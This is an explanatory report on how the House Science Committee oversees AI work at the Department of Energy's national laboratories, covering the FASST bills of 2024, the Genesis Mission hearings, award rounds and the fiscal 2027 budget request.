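# House Science Committee oversight of AI work at the Department of Energy's national laboratories

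## What the committee oversees and what it can compel

The US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology writes laws for federal civilian research and checks how agencies carry them out. The agencies it oversees include NASA, the National Science Foundation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement and technical standards. It also oversees the research side of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since 2024, two administrations have tried to build a national AI program around those laboratories. The Biden administration's DOE proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), and President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025.

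Republicans controlled the House in 2025 and 2026. Brian Babin of Texas chaired the committee, and Zoe Lofgren of California was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The Energy Subcommittee has jurisdiction over DOE research. Randy Weber of Texas chaired it, and Deborah Ross of North Carolina was its ranking member.

### The laboratories and who pays for them

DOE owns the 17 national laboratories, but contractors operate all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. The contractors are universities, nonprofit research organizations, companies, and partnerships among these. Argonne, outside Chicago, is government property, for example, but its scientists work for a company that the University of Chicago set up. The department steers the contractor-run laboratories through its contracts, yearly performance reviews and,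 above all, funding.

That money comes program by program. Each DOE office funds research in its own field, so several offices can fund the same laboratory. The Office of Science funds basic research in physics, chemistry, materials, biology and computing, as well as the large civilian supercomputers. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency inside DOE, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and the three laboratories that design and engineer them: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ten laboratories, including Argonne and Oak Ridge, fall solely within the Office of Science, according to the committee's briefing paper for a June 2026 hearing, which appears in Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The remaining four developed around applied work on nuclear power, fossil fuels, renewable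 energy and environmental cleanup.

NNSA is much larger than the Office of Science. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration requested $53.91 billion for the whole department, including $32.80 billion for NNSA and $7.14 billion for the Office of Science. Their work overlaps, however. Scientists at the weapons laboratories also do unclassified research for the Office of Science, and Livermore's largest supercomputer, though intended for weapons work, uses much the same technology as the civilian machines.

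### Which committee handles what

Rule X of the House of Representatives divides subjects among its standing committees. According to the House Science Committee's *Jurisdiction and Rules*, the committee has jurisdiction over all energy research and "all federally owned or operated non-military energy laboratories". The Armed Services Committee has jurisdiction over military uses of nuclear energy, including NNSA and its weapons programs. The Energy and Commerce Committee covers national energy policy and the general management of DOE. The briefing paper calculates that the Science Committee oversees $12.53 billion of the department's annual budget, which is less than a quarter.

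The Science Committee writes authorizations for DOE's civilian research, while the Appropriations Committee, through its energy and water subcommittee, writes the appropriations. Congress normally passes these as separate laws. An authorization creates a program, says what it is for and may set a ceiling on spending. An appropriation, usually annual, provides the money. A program can therefore be authorized but receive no money, or run for years on appropriations after its authorization has lapsed.

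In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at DOE FY2027 Budget Request Hearing*, Lofgren (2026) claimed that the committee has "sole jurisdiction in the House" over authorizing DOE's nonmilitary research. That is correct for authorization, but other committees share in the broader oversight of DOE. House Science Committee Democrats' *Top Committee Leaders Press Energy Department for Answers on Detrimental Departmental Policies* lists the Democrats who signed a letter to DOE about frozen funds and suspended programs. They were the senior Democrats of five committees: Science, Energy and Commerce, and Appropriations in the House, and the energy and appropriations committees in the Senate.

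Responsibility for AI is also split within the Science Committee. The Energy Subcommittee oversees the DOE laboratories. The Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired, handles general AI policy and NIST. Either panel could reasonably take up a question about an AI model at Oak Ridge.

### The Genesis Mission and the new DOE

Trump created the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. He directed DOE to build a shared platform from the government's scientific data, AI models trained on that data, the laboratories' supercomputers, and automated laboratories where robots carry out experiments. In principle, a model proposes an experiment, the machines run it, and the result is used to improve the model. Zhang (2026) reported in *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing* that the stated goal is to double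 US research productivity. The administration set a deadline of a decade. Genesis began as a presidential order, without an authorization from Congress, so the Science Committee did not design it. The committee has jurisdiction over only part of the program, because Genesis draws on the weapons laboratories as well as the civilian ones.

In the same month, DOE set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, an Office of Fusion, and an office for strategy and technology roadmaps. It put all three under the under secretary for science, who also supervises the Office of Science. DOE can reorganize itself, but it needs appropriators to fund new budget lines, and House appropriators did not fund the AI and quantum office in their fiscal 2027 bill.

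Babin welcomed the reorganization, arguing in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin* that the administration had inherited a department that had drifted from basic science toward applied research, which industry has more reason to fund for itself. Lofgren accused DOE of illegally eliminating the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, which Congress had established by statute, as a working office. Zhang noted that the office is missing from the new organization chart, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that it had lost 85% of its staff in 2025. Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that several dozen people still oversee the same projects from other parts of the department.

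Two months before the reorganization, DOE merged the Office of Science's six outside advisory committees, one for each discipline, into a single committee. Congress lost a source of published advice that members could compare with the department's own account. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a physicist, complained that the department now announces projects "without the independent set of eyes". Wright replied, on fusion at least, that DOE now hears from more voices than before.

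### The tools, and who holds them

Most of the committee's work, including its hearings, requires no legal force. The *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* require the chair to announce a hearing's date and subject, normally a week ahead. Members of the two parties take turns questioning each witness for five minutes apiece and have ten days after the hearing to send written questions. The minority cannot call its own hearing, but it has the right to bring its own witnesses for at least one day of any hearing on a measure or matter if a majority of the minority members ask before the hearing ends. In February 2025, the Energy Subcommittee held one of its first hearings of the year on the national laboratories. The House Science Committee lists later subcommittee hearings on loan guarantees, fusion and underground energy.

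Any member can introduce a bill, and bipartisan bills are fairly common in this committee. Lofgren and Obernolte introduced a fusion bill together in September 2026. But a bill reaches the full House only if the committee votes to send it there with a majority of its members present, and the majority party controls that vote.

Members can send letters to agencies and companies without a vote or permission, which is why a minority writes so many of them. Recipients face no legal penalty for ignoring them. In October 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Press Releases*, Democratic committee leaders asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

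GAO is useful to a minority because its policy gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's, and it has a statutory right to agency records. Lofgren wrote to it in May 2026 about the National Science Foundation's research on the scientific workforce. Members can also ask an agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letters* includes their December 2, 2026, request for the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate alleged conflicts of interest involving the chipmaker Nvidia. Auditors work slowly, though, and they can issue findings and recommendations but cannot compel a cabinet secretary to appear at a hearing.

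The committee can, at least on paper, compel testimony and documents with a subpoena, a legal order that only the chair can issue. The chair must notify the ranking member first and, where practicable, consult her 24 hours ahead, but she has no veto. The chair also authorizes depositions (sworn questioning outside a hearing) and must approve any investigation in the committee's name. The committee can issue an investigative report as its own only after a majority vote. The minority gets a third of the committee's budget, after shared administrative salaries, to pay for its own staff and travel, so it can hire investigators, but they have no power to compel testimony or documents.

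Subpoenas are hard to enforce against the executive branch. If an official refuses to comply, the full House can vote to hold that official in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to the same president, decides whether to prosecute. The House can sue instead, but such suits have often taken years. The surest way to pressure an agency is through its budget, which the appropriations committees control.

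### Sixteen months without the secretary

Wright's dealings with the committee show how little a minority can do alone. He took office in February 2025. That December, Babin held a hearing on the Genesis Mission with Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, as the witness. Lofgren (2025), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Statement at Hearing on Genesis Mission*, objected to holding it before Wright had appeared. Wright first testified on June 10, 2026, more than 16 months after he took office, and Lofgren told him that it was the first time the two had spoken. Babin could have threatened a subpoena at any point in those months, but Lofgren could only protest in her opening statements.

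Secretary Wright's appearance before the committee did not settle much either. Lofgren asked him about a GAO finding that DOE's 2025 spending had departed from what Congress appropriated. Wright said he knew of the report and that the matter was with the White House budget office. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked for a plan that DOE had agreed to produce by March for the demonstrations office. Wright said he would have to check with his staff.

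Wright also denied that politics played any part in DOE's cancellation of more than 300 clean-energy grants. A court had ruled in April that the terminations unlawfully targeted recipients in Democratic-led states. In August Lofgren and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Environment Subcommittee, referred Wright to the Justice Department for lying to Congress (Picon 2026, *Democrats refer Wright to DOJ over grant comments*). The department is free to ignore such a referral.

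In a September 28 letter, Lofgren listed three requests to DOE that she described as months overdue. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026) says she wanted the names of the officials who reviewed DOE's awards, the one-page summaries they worked from, and the assessments behind each award that DOE terminated in May and October 2025. On October 16 she wrote again about all her outstanding requests to DOE and gave Wright until November 6. House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026) reports that she also complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that day that his department had not produced a single document in nearly two years. Both sources give Lofgren's side. The three requests in the September letter don't concern AI, and they are relevant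 to the laboratories' AI work only as a sign of how DOE treats questions it has no legal duty to answer.

### The change of control

Lofgren's deadline fell three days after the midterm election of November 3, 2026, in which Democrats won both the House and the Senate. The next morning she announced that she would seek the chair. She said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2026) that the investigations Democrats had run from the minority would continue. She spoke of responsible AI regulation and support for quantum research and fusion, but did not mention Genesis or the national laboratories. Two weeks before the election, Daniel (2026) had called her "poised to become chair" in *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*.

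Babin remains chair and keeps the subpoena power until the new Congress meets in January 2027. The committee must then adopt new rules. If it keeps its current subpoena rule, the power will pass to the next chair, and Republicans will be able to request information by letter but not compel it.

In the meantime, Lofgren has tried to preserve records that the committee might later subpoena. On November 12 she sent preservation letters to more than 30 companies, individuals and federal agencies, telling them to keep any records that might matter to the committee's oversight. Democrats in Congress had used such letters since at least the winter, according to Inside Political Law's *The Paper Trail Starts Now* (2026), an article on a law-firm blog. The letters don't require recipients to hand anything over, but they put them on notice, so that destroying a file afterward looks deliberate. In House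 Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026), Lofgren warned private recipients that Congress might treat a failure to comply as obstruction.

The investigation does not seem to target the laboratories. *Democrats Plan Investigation Into Climate and Science Cuts Under Trump* (Halper, 2026) describes three main subjects: a government investment in the mining company USA Rare Earth, a DOE report that questioned mainstream climate science, and the administration's attempt to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Recipients of the letters include USA Rare Earth, the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, the climate report's authors, the National Science Foundation and NASA. Halper reported nothing about Genesis or AI at the national laboratories. DOE has to keep its Genesis records anyway,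 because the Federal Records Act, which Lofgren cited in her letters to agency heads, requires every federal agency to preserve records of its policies and decisions.

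## The Senate's FASST proposal and the House committee's answer

Eighteen months before Trump created the Genesis Mission, the Biden administration proposed FASST, a DOE program with much the same aim. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced it at an AI exposition in Washington on May 7, 2024. According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), Turk asked the audience to imagine a counterpart to ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". DOE would train such models on its own scientific data, then adapt them for basic research, energy and national security.

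### The case for the program

Rick Stevens, who headed computing research at Argonne, outlined the plan a few weeks later to DOE's advisory committee on scientific computing, since merged with five others. The American Institute of Physics's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) reports that he gave 11 examples of possible foundation models (large AI models that users can adapt to many tasks), in fields from particle physics to the electric grid. Each would take about 100 people to develop and evaluate. DOE would have to hire roughly 2,000 more staff and reorganize its data so that models could learn from it. The work could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, which can each perform a billion billion calculations a second. DOE would then have to build more machines or displace other research from the existing ones.

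Stevens said US companies led the world in commercial AI, but that the government was investing too little in noncommercial AI and companies could not afford to do the work for science. That September, Lofgren (2024) made a broader point, telling the Science Committee that parts of the government's AI capability "currently lag industry" while foreign adversaries were investing at scale.

Joe Manchin, the West Virginia independent who chaired the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, emphasized the foreign threat at a hearing on September 12. He displayed a chart that gave China 37% in artificial intelligence and the United States 13%, and presented these figures as a measure of capability. But according to the committee's hearing record, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), the chart ranked countries by their share of high-quality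 research papers. A country can publish more papers and still have weaker models. On the same chart, the United States led China in quantum computing, 34% to 15%.

The sponsors had better evidence for what the laboratories could contribute. The laboratories ran the two fastest supercomputers in the world, employed about 40,000 scientists and engineers, and held data from decades of experiments. Some of that data was classified, and the weapons laboratories had staff cleared to use it, as few AI companies did. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told the senators that his laboratory had worked with Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD on software that could train a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron signed a letter supporting the Senate bill, though all five sell or design computing hardware and could expect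 business from it.

DOE did not have the money to carry out FASST. Stevens said President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave the department a mandate to pursue FASST's goals, but only with existing appropriations. For fiscal 2025, DOE requested $455 million for AI-related projects, 53% more than it spent in fiscal 2023.

### The Senate bill

Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the Department of Energy AI Act, S. 4664, on July 10, 2024. It would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in all. The yearly figure was more than five times DOE's AI request for 2025.

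The *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) would have given the energy secretary 180 days to set up "a centralized AI program", according to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. DOE would have prepared training data, built computing systems, developed AI models and adapted them to particular problems. It would also have evaluated the dangers of advanced AI.

Much of the research would have happened at new centers, which the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski's *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (2024) calls "AI research clusters". DOE would choose hosts for at least eight centers through a competition among the national laboratories. Each center would get at least $30 million a year for five to seven years and would have to set a research goal it could reach within seven years. The bill also reserved a tenth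 of the money for education and training, and it required DOE to hire at least 500 new researchers. With eight centers, the minimums for the centers and for education and training come to at most $480 million a year. The secretary would have had wide discretion over the other $1.9 billion.

Manchin wanted to concentrate the work at DOE. At the September hearing, he asked whether Congress, in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, had funded the National Science Foundation to recreate what the laboratories already had. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, replied that the two agencies were complementary. She said the foundation trains people and funds researchers across the country, while DOE takes on problems that need large teams and large machines.

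DOE had created Fu's office by choice. The bill would have established an office with a nearly identical name in law, so that a later secretary could not abolish it through a reorganization. The office would assess where the country was falling behind in new technologies, coordinate DOE's response, and be required to send Congress a plan with five years of budget projections.

The remaining provisions dealt with energy. DOE would use AI to speed up environmental permits for energy projects, for example by searching past reviews and drafting documents. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate electricity transmission, would have to begin writing rules on using computing to process power plants' applications to connect to the grid. DOE would also report to Congress on the growth of data centers and their electricity demand.

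### The House bill

Brandon Williams, a New York Republican who then chaired the Energy Subcommittee, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671 on September 18, 2024. The sponsors said in Nextgov's *House bill looks to expand Energy’s AI research and development* (2024) that the bill would authorize FASST. Its text never mentions FASST, but it covers much of the same work and would have required a strategic plan based on the same two laboratory workshop reports as the Senate proposal.

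The House sponsors built on the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of an annual defense bill and which established an AI research program at DOE. Williams and Bonamici proposed to amend the part of that act that concerns DOE, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department’s AI R&D work gets a boost in bipartisan House bill*. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would replace that part in full, with a longer list of research topics and detailed instructions on data, computing and partnerships.

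The bill would have authorized $300 million a year for fiscal 2025 through 2030, or $1.8 billion in all. AIP's figures imply that DOE spent roughly $300 million on AI-related projects in fiscal 2023. If the two figures cover similar work, the House sponsors proposed authorizing about as much a year as DOE already spent, and less than it had just requested.

| | Senate bill, S. 4664, as introduced | House bill, H.R. 9671, as introduced |
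|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Create a central DOE program, FASST, to develop and deploy advanced AI | Update and expand DOE's existing AI research program |
| Money | $2.4 billion a year; $12 billion in all | $300 million a year; $1.8 billion in all |
| Duration | Five years from enactment | Fiscal 2025 through 2030 |
| Partners | Laboratories host the centers and work with companies and universities | Universities, laboratories, companies, nonprofits and public research agencies can all receive awards |
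| New offices and centers | Office of Critical and Emerging Technology; at least eight laboratory centers | No new office; at least two research institutes and one data center testbed |
| Leaves out | Any specific duty to avoid duplicating the National Science Foundation's work | FASST's name, any mention of NNSA, the grid rulemaking and the hiring quota |

Most of the provisions missing from the House bill fall under other House committees. Manchin's committee handled the laboratories, energy policy and the grid regulator, so he could put all three in one bill. In the House, Armed Services oversees NNSA, and Energy and Commerce oversees grid regulation. Williams and Bonamici left both out, and the House referred their bill to the Science Committee alone. The bill covers permitting only as a research topic. It includes some national security work, such as classified computing systems, but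 the DOE offices it lists for coordination are all civilian.

The House bill was also less favorable to the laboratories. They would have competed with universities and companies for research awards, whereas only a laboratory could host one of the centers in the Senate proposal. The Science Committee also oversees the National Science Foundation, which may be why the House bill would have required DOE to coordinate with it. Earlier that September, the committee had approved the CREATE AI Act, which would authorize a shared national pool of computing and data for AI researchers. The foundation was already leading a pilot version.

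### The markup

On September 25, a week after H.R. 9671 was introduced, the committee held a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full House. The committee lists three amendments. Williams offered a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the bill's sponsor. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, added consultation with state and local governments to the report on data centers' energy use. Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, added an assessment of whether new data centers would leave less electricity for the public.

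Members approved all three amendments and the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how anyone voted. But nobody demanded a recorded vote, which suggests the bill had little organized opposition.

The leaders' statements were friendly and brief. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the committee, said in House Science Committee Republicans' *Science Committee Passes Four Bipartisan Bills* that the day's energy bills would "help propel innovative work" at DOE. Lofgren described the committee as the leader on AI policy in Congress. In her opening statement, she endorsed the national security argument for the program but did not mention that the Senate's version would cost eight times as much a year. Both parties evidently wanted DOE to do more with AI, but the committee had not committed to a program on the scale Stevens had described.

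### How the bills died

After the markup, Axios reported that some AI legislation might move after the November election. The Senate energy committee approved a heavily amended S. 4664 on November 19. The revised text, which the U.S. Congress published two days later, kept the eight centers, the new office and the 500 researchers. It dropped the minimum funding for each center and the $2.4 billion a year, which had been far more than the House proposed, and gave no figure for FASST.

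The senators also added a section on foreign visitors to the laboratories. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, had complained at the September hearing that DOE was not taking Chinese espionage seriously. Under the new section, DOE's counterintelligence office would advise laboratories on risky visitors from certain countries. The energy secretary would report every quarter to the intelligence committees and six other House committees, but not to the Science Committee.

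AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) and *Department of Energy AI Act of 2024* (2024) list the committee votes as the last actions on the two bills, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Two of the four sponsors left Congress at the same time. Manchin retired, and Williams, who later became head of NNSA, had lost his seat.

Neither bill seems to have returned under its own name. In April 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, put a DOE research program into a much larger bill, H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Its contents list gives section 251 the same heading as the central section of H.R. 9671, "Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program". Lieu's bill also covers AI standards, education, deepfakes and whistleblowers, so the DOE program would have to survive negotiations over many unrelated subjects.

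The Science Committee had a chance to revive the DOE bill by itself in June 2026, when it marked up ten AI bills. *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement* (Lofgren, 2026) lists several with the same titles as bills from 2024, including the CREATE AI Act, but none was a DOE AI act.

### Money first, then an order

By then DOE had money and instructions for AI work from a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025. Section 50404 gave DOE $150 million, which it had to commit by the end of September 2026. The laboratories were to work with companies to prepare DOE's scientific data for AI and to begin developing "self-improving" models for science and engineering.

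Section 50404 appropriated a sixteenth of what the original Senate bill would have authorized for a single year. But DOE could spend this money, while the figures in the 2024 bills were only ceilings on later appropriations. The provision came from the Senate energy committee's part of the law. It contained little of the detail in either 2024 bill: no minimum number of centers, no new office and no hiring target.

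Trump's Genesis order followed in November. On December 2, 2025, House Republicans introduced H.R. 6360, which would give the order "the force and effect of law". AIP's *Growth, Energy, and National Excellence through Science, Innovation, and Security (GENESIS) Act* (2025) lists two co-sponsors, both Republicans. H.R. 9671, by contrast, had a sponsor from each party.

### A statute or an executive program

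Supporters of an executive program can argue that it is faster than legislation. DOE announced FASST in May 2024, and Congress adjourned eight months later without passing either bill. Trump could start Genesis with a signature because DOE already had the laboratories, the computers and, under the 2020 act, a legal basis for AI research. AI also changes faster than Congress usually legislates. The Senate bill defined frontier AI to include any model with more than a trillion parameters, and DOE could not have changed that threshold without another act of Congress. This objection is weaker against the House bill, which listed broad research topics and set no such threshold.

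The case for a statute is that it lasts longer than an executive order. The Senate sponsors cited Biden's 2023 AI order as one source of DOE's responsibilities, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A later president could do the same to Genesis. Laboratories need years to hire staff and build supercomputers, so a program that depends on one president is a poor basis for either. A statute would also let members decide in advance what DOE must tell them about the money and who can compete for it.

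A statute gives Congress and the courts a written standard to hold DOE to, though the department's treatment of the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations suggests that a statute does not guarantee compliance. Under either 2024 bill, Congress could have checked whether DOE had opened the required centers or institutes, and DOE would have had to send Congress its plans or yearly results. H.R. 9671 would have required DOE to send the strategic plan specifically to the Science Committee.

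Congress controls an executive program mainly through its funding, which appropriators can cap or put conditions on each year. The Genesis order requires the energy secretary to report annually to the president but requires no matching report to Congress. The GENESIS Act would protect the order from repeal by a later president, and unless members rewrote the order's terms, it would make that reporting arrangement permanent too.

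## The Genesis Mission before the committee: faster science or a tax on other research

In February 2024, three months before DOE announced FASST, the Energy Subcommittee and the Research and Technology Subcommittee held a joint hearing on AI in scientific discovery. Brandon Williams, who would sponsor the House bill that September, wanted DOE to lead. In his opening statement, which committee Republicans published, he argued that DOE already had the data, the experimental facilities and four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. He expected it to work with other agencies. DOE was giving the National Science Foundation's pilot program for AI researchers time on Summit, an Oak Ridge supercomputer, and NASA had used it to simulate Mars landings.

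Democrats did not object to the Genesis Mission's aim of speeding up science. Deborah Ross told the committee in December 2025 that the mission had "the potential to double American research productivity within a decade", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The parties disagreed over where the money would come from and who would check DOE's decisions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked how anyone would measure success.

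Committee members argued about Genesis mainly at three hearings of the full committee. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and leader of the mission, testified on December 10, 2025, with all 17 laboratory directors sitting behind him. Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified on June 10, 2026, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, on July 22. Obernolte's Research and Technology Subcommittee had questioned Kratsios in January, but about the administration's general AI policy, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* records.

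### The arguments for and against

Gil told members that DOE would extend AI beyond language and code to physics, chemistry and engineering. Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, described "closed loops" between computers and experiments. He said at the hearing that DOE had already built some. In such a loop, a scientist poses a question, and the software reserves time on a supercomputer, analyzes the results and starts an experiment.

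He said AI models could already work 100 to 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Gains of that size are plausible for single steps, such as a long simulation that a trained model can replace. But a research project also has slow steps, like making samples and running instruments, that limit how much the whole project can speed up. That is a good reason to automate laboratories as well as calculations, but research as a whole is unlikely to speed up a thousandfold.

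Gil also made a security argument, warning that an adversary that adopted these methods first would be 1,000 times better, not 10% better. He named China as the only peer competitor. The one failure he worried about was moving too slowly, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. Babin took up the same theme in an opening statement that House Science Committee Republicans published, and he promised that Genesis would help scientists, not replace them.

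Ross objected that the administration was weakening the institutions Genesis depends on. It had proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for fiscal 2026, terminated billions of dollars in grants and, she said, "fired world-class scientists". A supporter of Genesis could accept all of this, because it is a case for funding the laboratories better. Bill Foster went further in June and argued that Genesis itself was taking money from other research. Zoe Lofgren made the broadest attack at the July hearing, which Republicans had titled "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science". She suggested adding "in the People's Republic of China" to that title (*Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities*, Lofgren, 2026).

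Some Democrats also worried about electricity. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia told Gil that data centers had raised his constituents' bills and his own. Gil replied that DOE was working toward a "renaissance" in nuclear and fusion energy. He expected the first fusion power plants in the early 2030s, so fusion would not lower bills before then.

### Measuring a doubling

Obernolte, who supports the mission, asked Wright in June how DOE would know whether it had doubled research productivity. Wright called the goal "a reasonable estimate of what could be achievable", Zhang reported. He offered two possible measures, how quickly researchers find new drugs and whether $1 trillion of annual spending could buy $2 trillion worth of progress.

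Neither suggestion would make a good test. One trillion dollars is roughly what the whole country spends on research and development, and by Gil's own figures the private sector does nearly 70% of that work, so most of any doubling would have to happen in companies that DOE does not run. To measure $2 trillion worth of progress, DOE would also need a way to put a dollar value on discoveries and a baseline from before Genesis began. Drug discovery is easier to time, but drug companies already use commercial AI, and DOE could not easily separate its own contribution from theirs.

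Gil had given more concrete measures in December: computing capacity, the size and quality of datasets, how well the models solve problems, and whether scientists use them. DOE can track all of these. But the first two measure what goes into research, and even the last two don't quite measure what comes out. DOE could double its computing capacity and get the same number of useful findings. When Jeff Hurd, a Colorado Republican, asked about timing, Gil did not commit to a timeframe.

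DOE has chosen several hundred Genesis teams from a very large pool of applicants, so it could run a better test by following the teams that narrowly missed selection and comparing their results with those of the winners. This would not measure national productivity, but it would give the committee some evidence of what Genesis adds.

### Awards and results so far

DOE announced its first Genesis awards, worth $320 million, on the day Gil testified. Most of the money went to the laboratories. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Argonne received $30 million for a consortium to build self-improving AI models for science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host models and data for outside researchers. Other awards combined computing with particle physics, nuclear science, and materials and chemistry.

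In the second round, DOE selected 278 projects on July 22, 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a $60 million, three-year effort to use AI to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. DOE had offered $293 million in all, and if it spends that amount, the other 277 projects will average about $840,000 each. Selection only opens negotiations, and DOE can still withdraw, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

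These numbers weaken the suspicion that Genesis serves only the laboratories and a few technology companies. The complaint about other research remains, because a chemist whose federal grant has ended can apply to Genesis only with a project that uses AI.

The Genesis Mission has produced few results so far. In December 2025, Gil cited automated workflows and projects in progress, including a search for substitutes for scarce minerals. Wright had just opened a largely automated system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for experiments on microbes that live without oxygen. These are tools for making discoveries, so they can't show that discoveries are coming faster. The teams chosen in July have had less than five months, which is too little time to judge them fairly.

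### The "Genesis tax"

Trump's executive order committed no money to Genesis, so DOE had to find it elsewhere. The July 2025 budget law provided $150 million for DOE's AI work and $115 million for NNSA's. Even if all $265 million had gone into the December awards, at least $55 million would have come from other appropriations.

Some of that money was already meant for AI. Zhang noted that DOE had opened a few of the competitions in 2024, well before Genesis existed. This gives both sides some support, because DOE could hardly have taken money from other fields for awards it had long planned, but Genesis was also bringing less new money to science than the announcement suggested.

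At the June hearing, Foster accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research programs. Wright answered that Genesis does not take money from the Office of Science's programs, because AI tools are useful in every field. But their usefulness doesn't show that other programs will keep their funding. A materials scientist may benefit from a shared AI model and still lose the grant that paid for the experiments.

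Wright came closer to conceding the point in another exchange that day. Christian Menefee, a Texas Democrat, asked about a proposed 54% cut to biological and environmental research. Wright defended it as moving money to "where it will make the most impact", and said Genesis would make hurricane forecasts much better. That may turn out to be a good trade, but biological and environmental research would still lose funding.

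In July, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to Genesis, with over 15 agencies taking part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that he told the committee the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. If the total falls while AI's share grows, other research has to shrink. However, the $5 billion overstates the effect because it includes datasets and the use of research facilities as well as grants.

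Lofgren asked Kratsios whether the administration was diverting Congress's 2026 appropriations to Genesis. He said he was "not familiar with those details", according to *House and Senate Committees Hold Hearings on the State of American Science*, a report from COSSA, an association of social science organizations. Two days later, *Nature* reported that his office was diverting National Science Foundation resources to its own priorities. Committee Democrats pursued this in their *Letter to Dir. Kratsios on OSTP Initiative* (2026). That allegation concerns the foundation's budget and is not evidence about DOE's.

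In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed similar reports that his own office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The critics' case about the 2026 money rests on press reports and a White House official's inability to answer the question, and DOE has responded with denials. An audit of what each research program received and spent that year could settle the matter.

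### The 2027 request

The critics have a stronger case with the fiscal 2027 budget, because the administration itself proposed the shift. The Office of Science received $8.25 billion in 2026, and the administration requested $7.14 billion for 2027, a cut of $1.11 billion, or 13%. But it also requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Together the two offices would receive $8.34 billion, about 1% more than the Office of Science received in 2026.

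The committee's briefing paper for the June hearing, which Hill Heat reproduces, breaks the request down by program:

| Millions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 request | Change | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and chemistry (Basic Energy Sciences) | 2,680 | 2,150 | −20% | 2,780 |
| Particle physics | 1,240 | 1,120 | −9% | 1,260 |
| Computing | 1,120 | 1,100 | −1% | 1,180 |
| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | −9% | 870 |
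| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | −54% | 800 |
| Fusion | 806 | 755 | −6% | 800 |
| Isotopes | 170 | 169 | −1% | 170 |
| **Office of Science, including other costs** | **8,250** | **7,140** | **−13%** | **8,530** |
| Office of AI and Quantum | none | 1,200 | new | 0 |

The cuts to the seven programs total about $1.24 billion, close to the amount requested for AI and quantum. Four-fifths of the cuts would come from two programs: materials and chemistry, and biological and environmental research.

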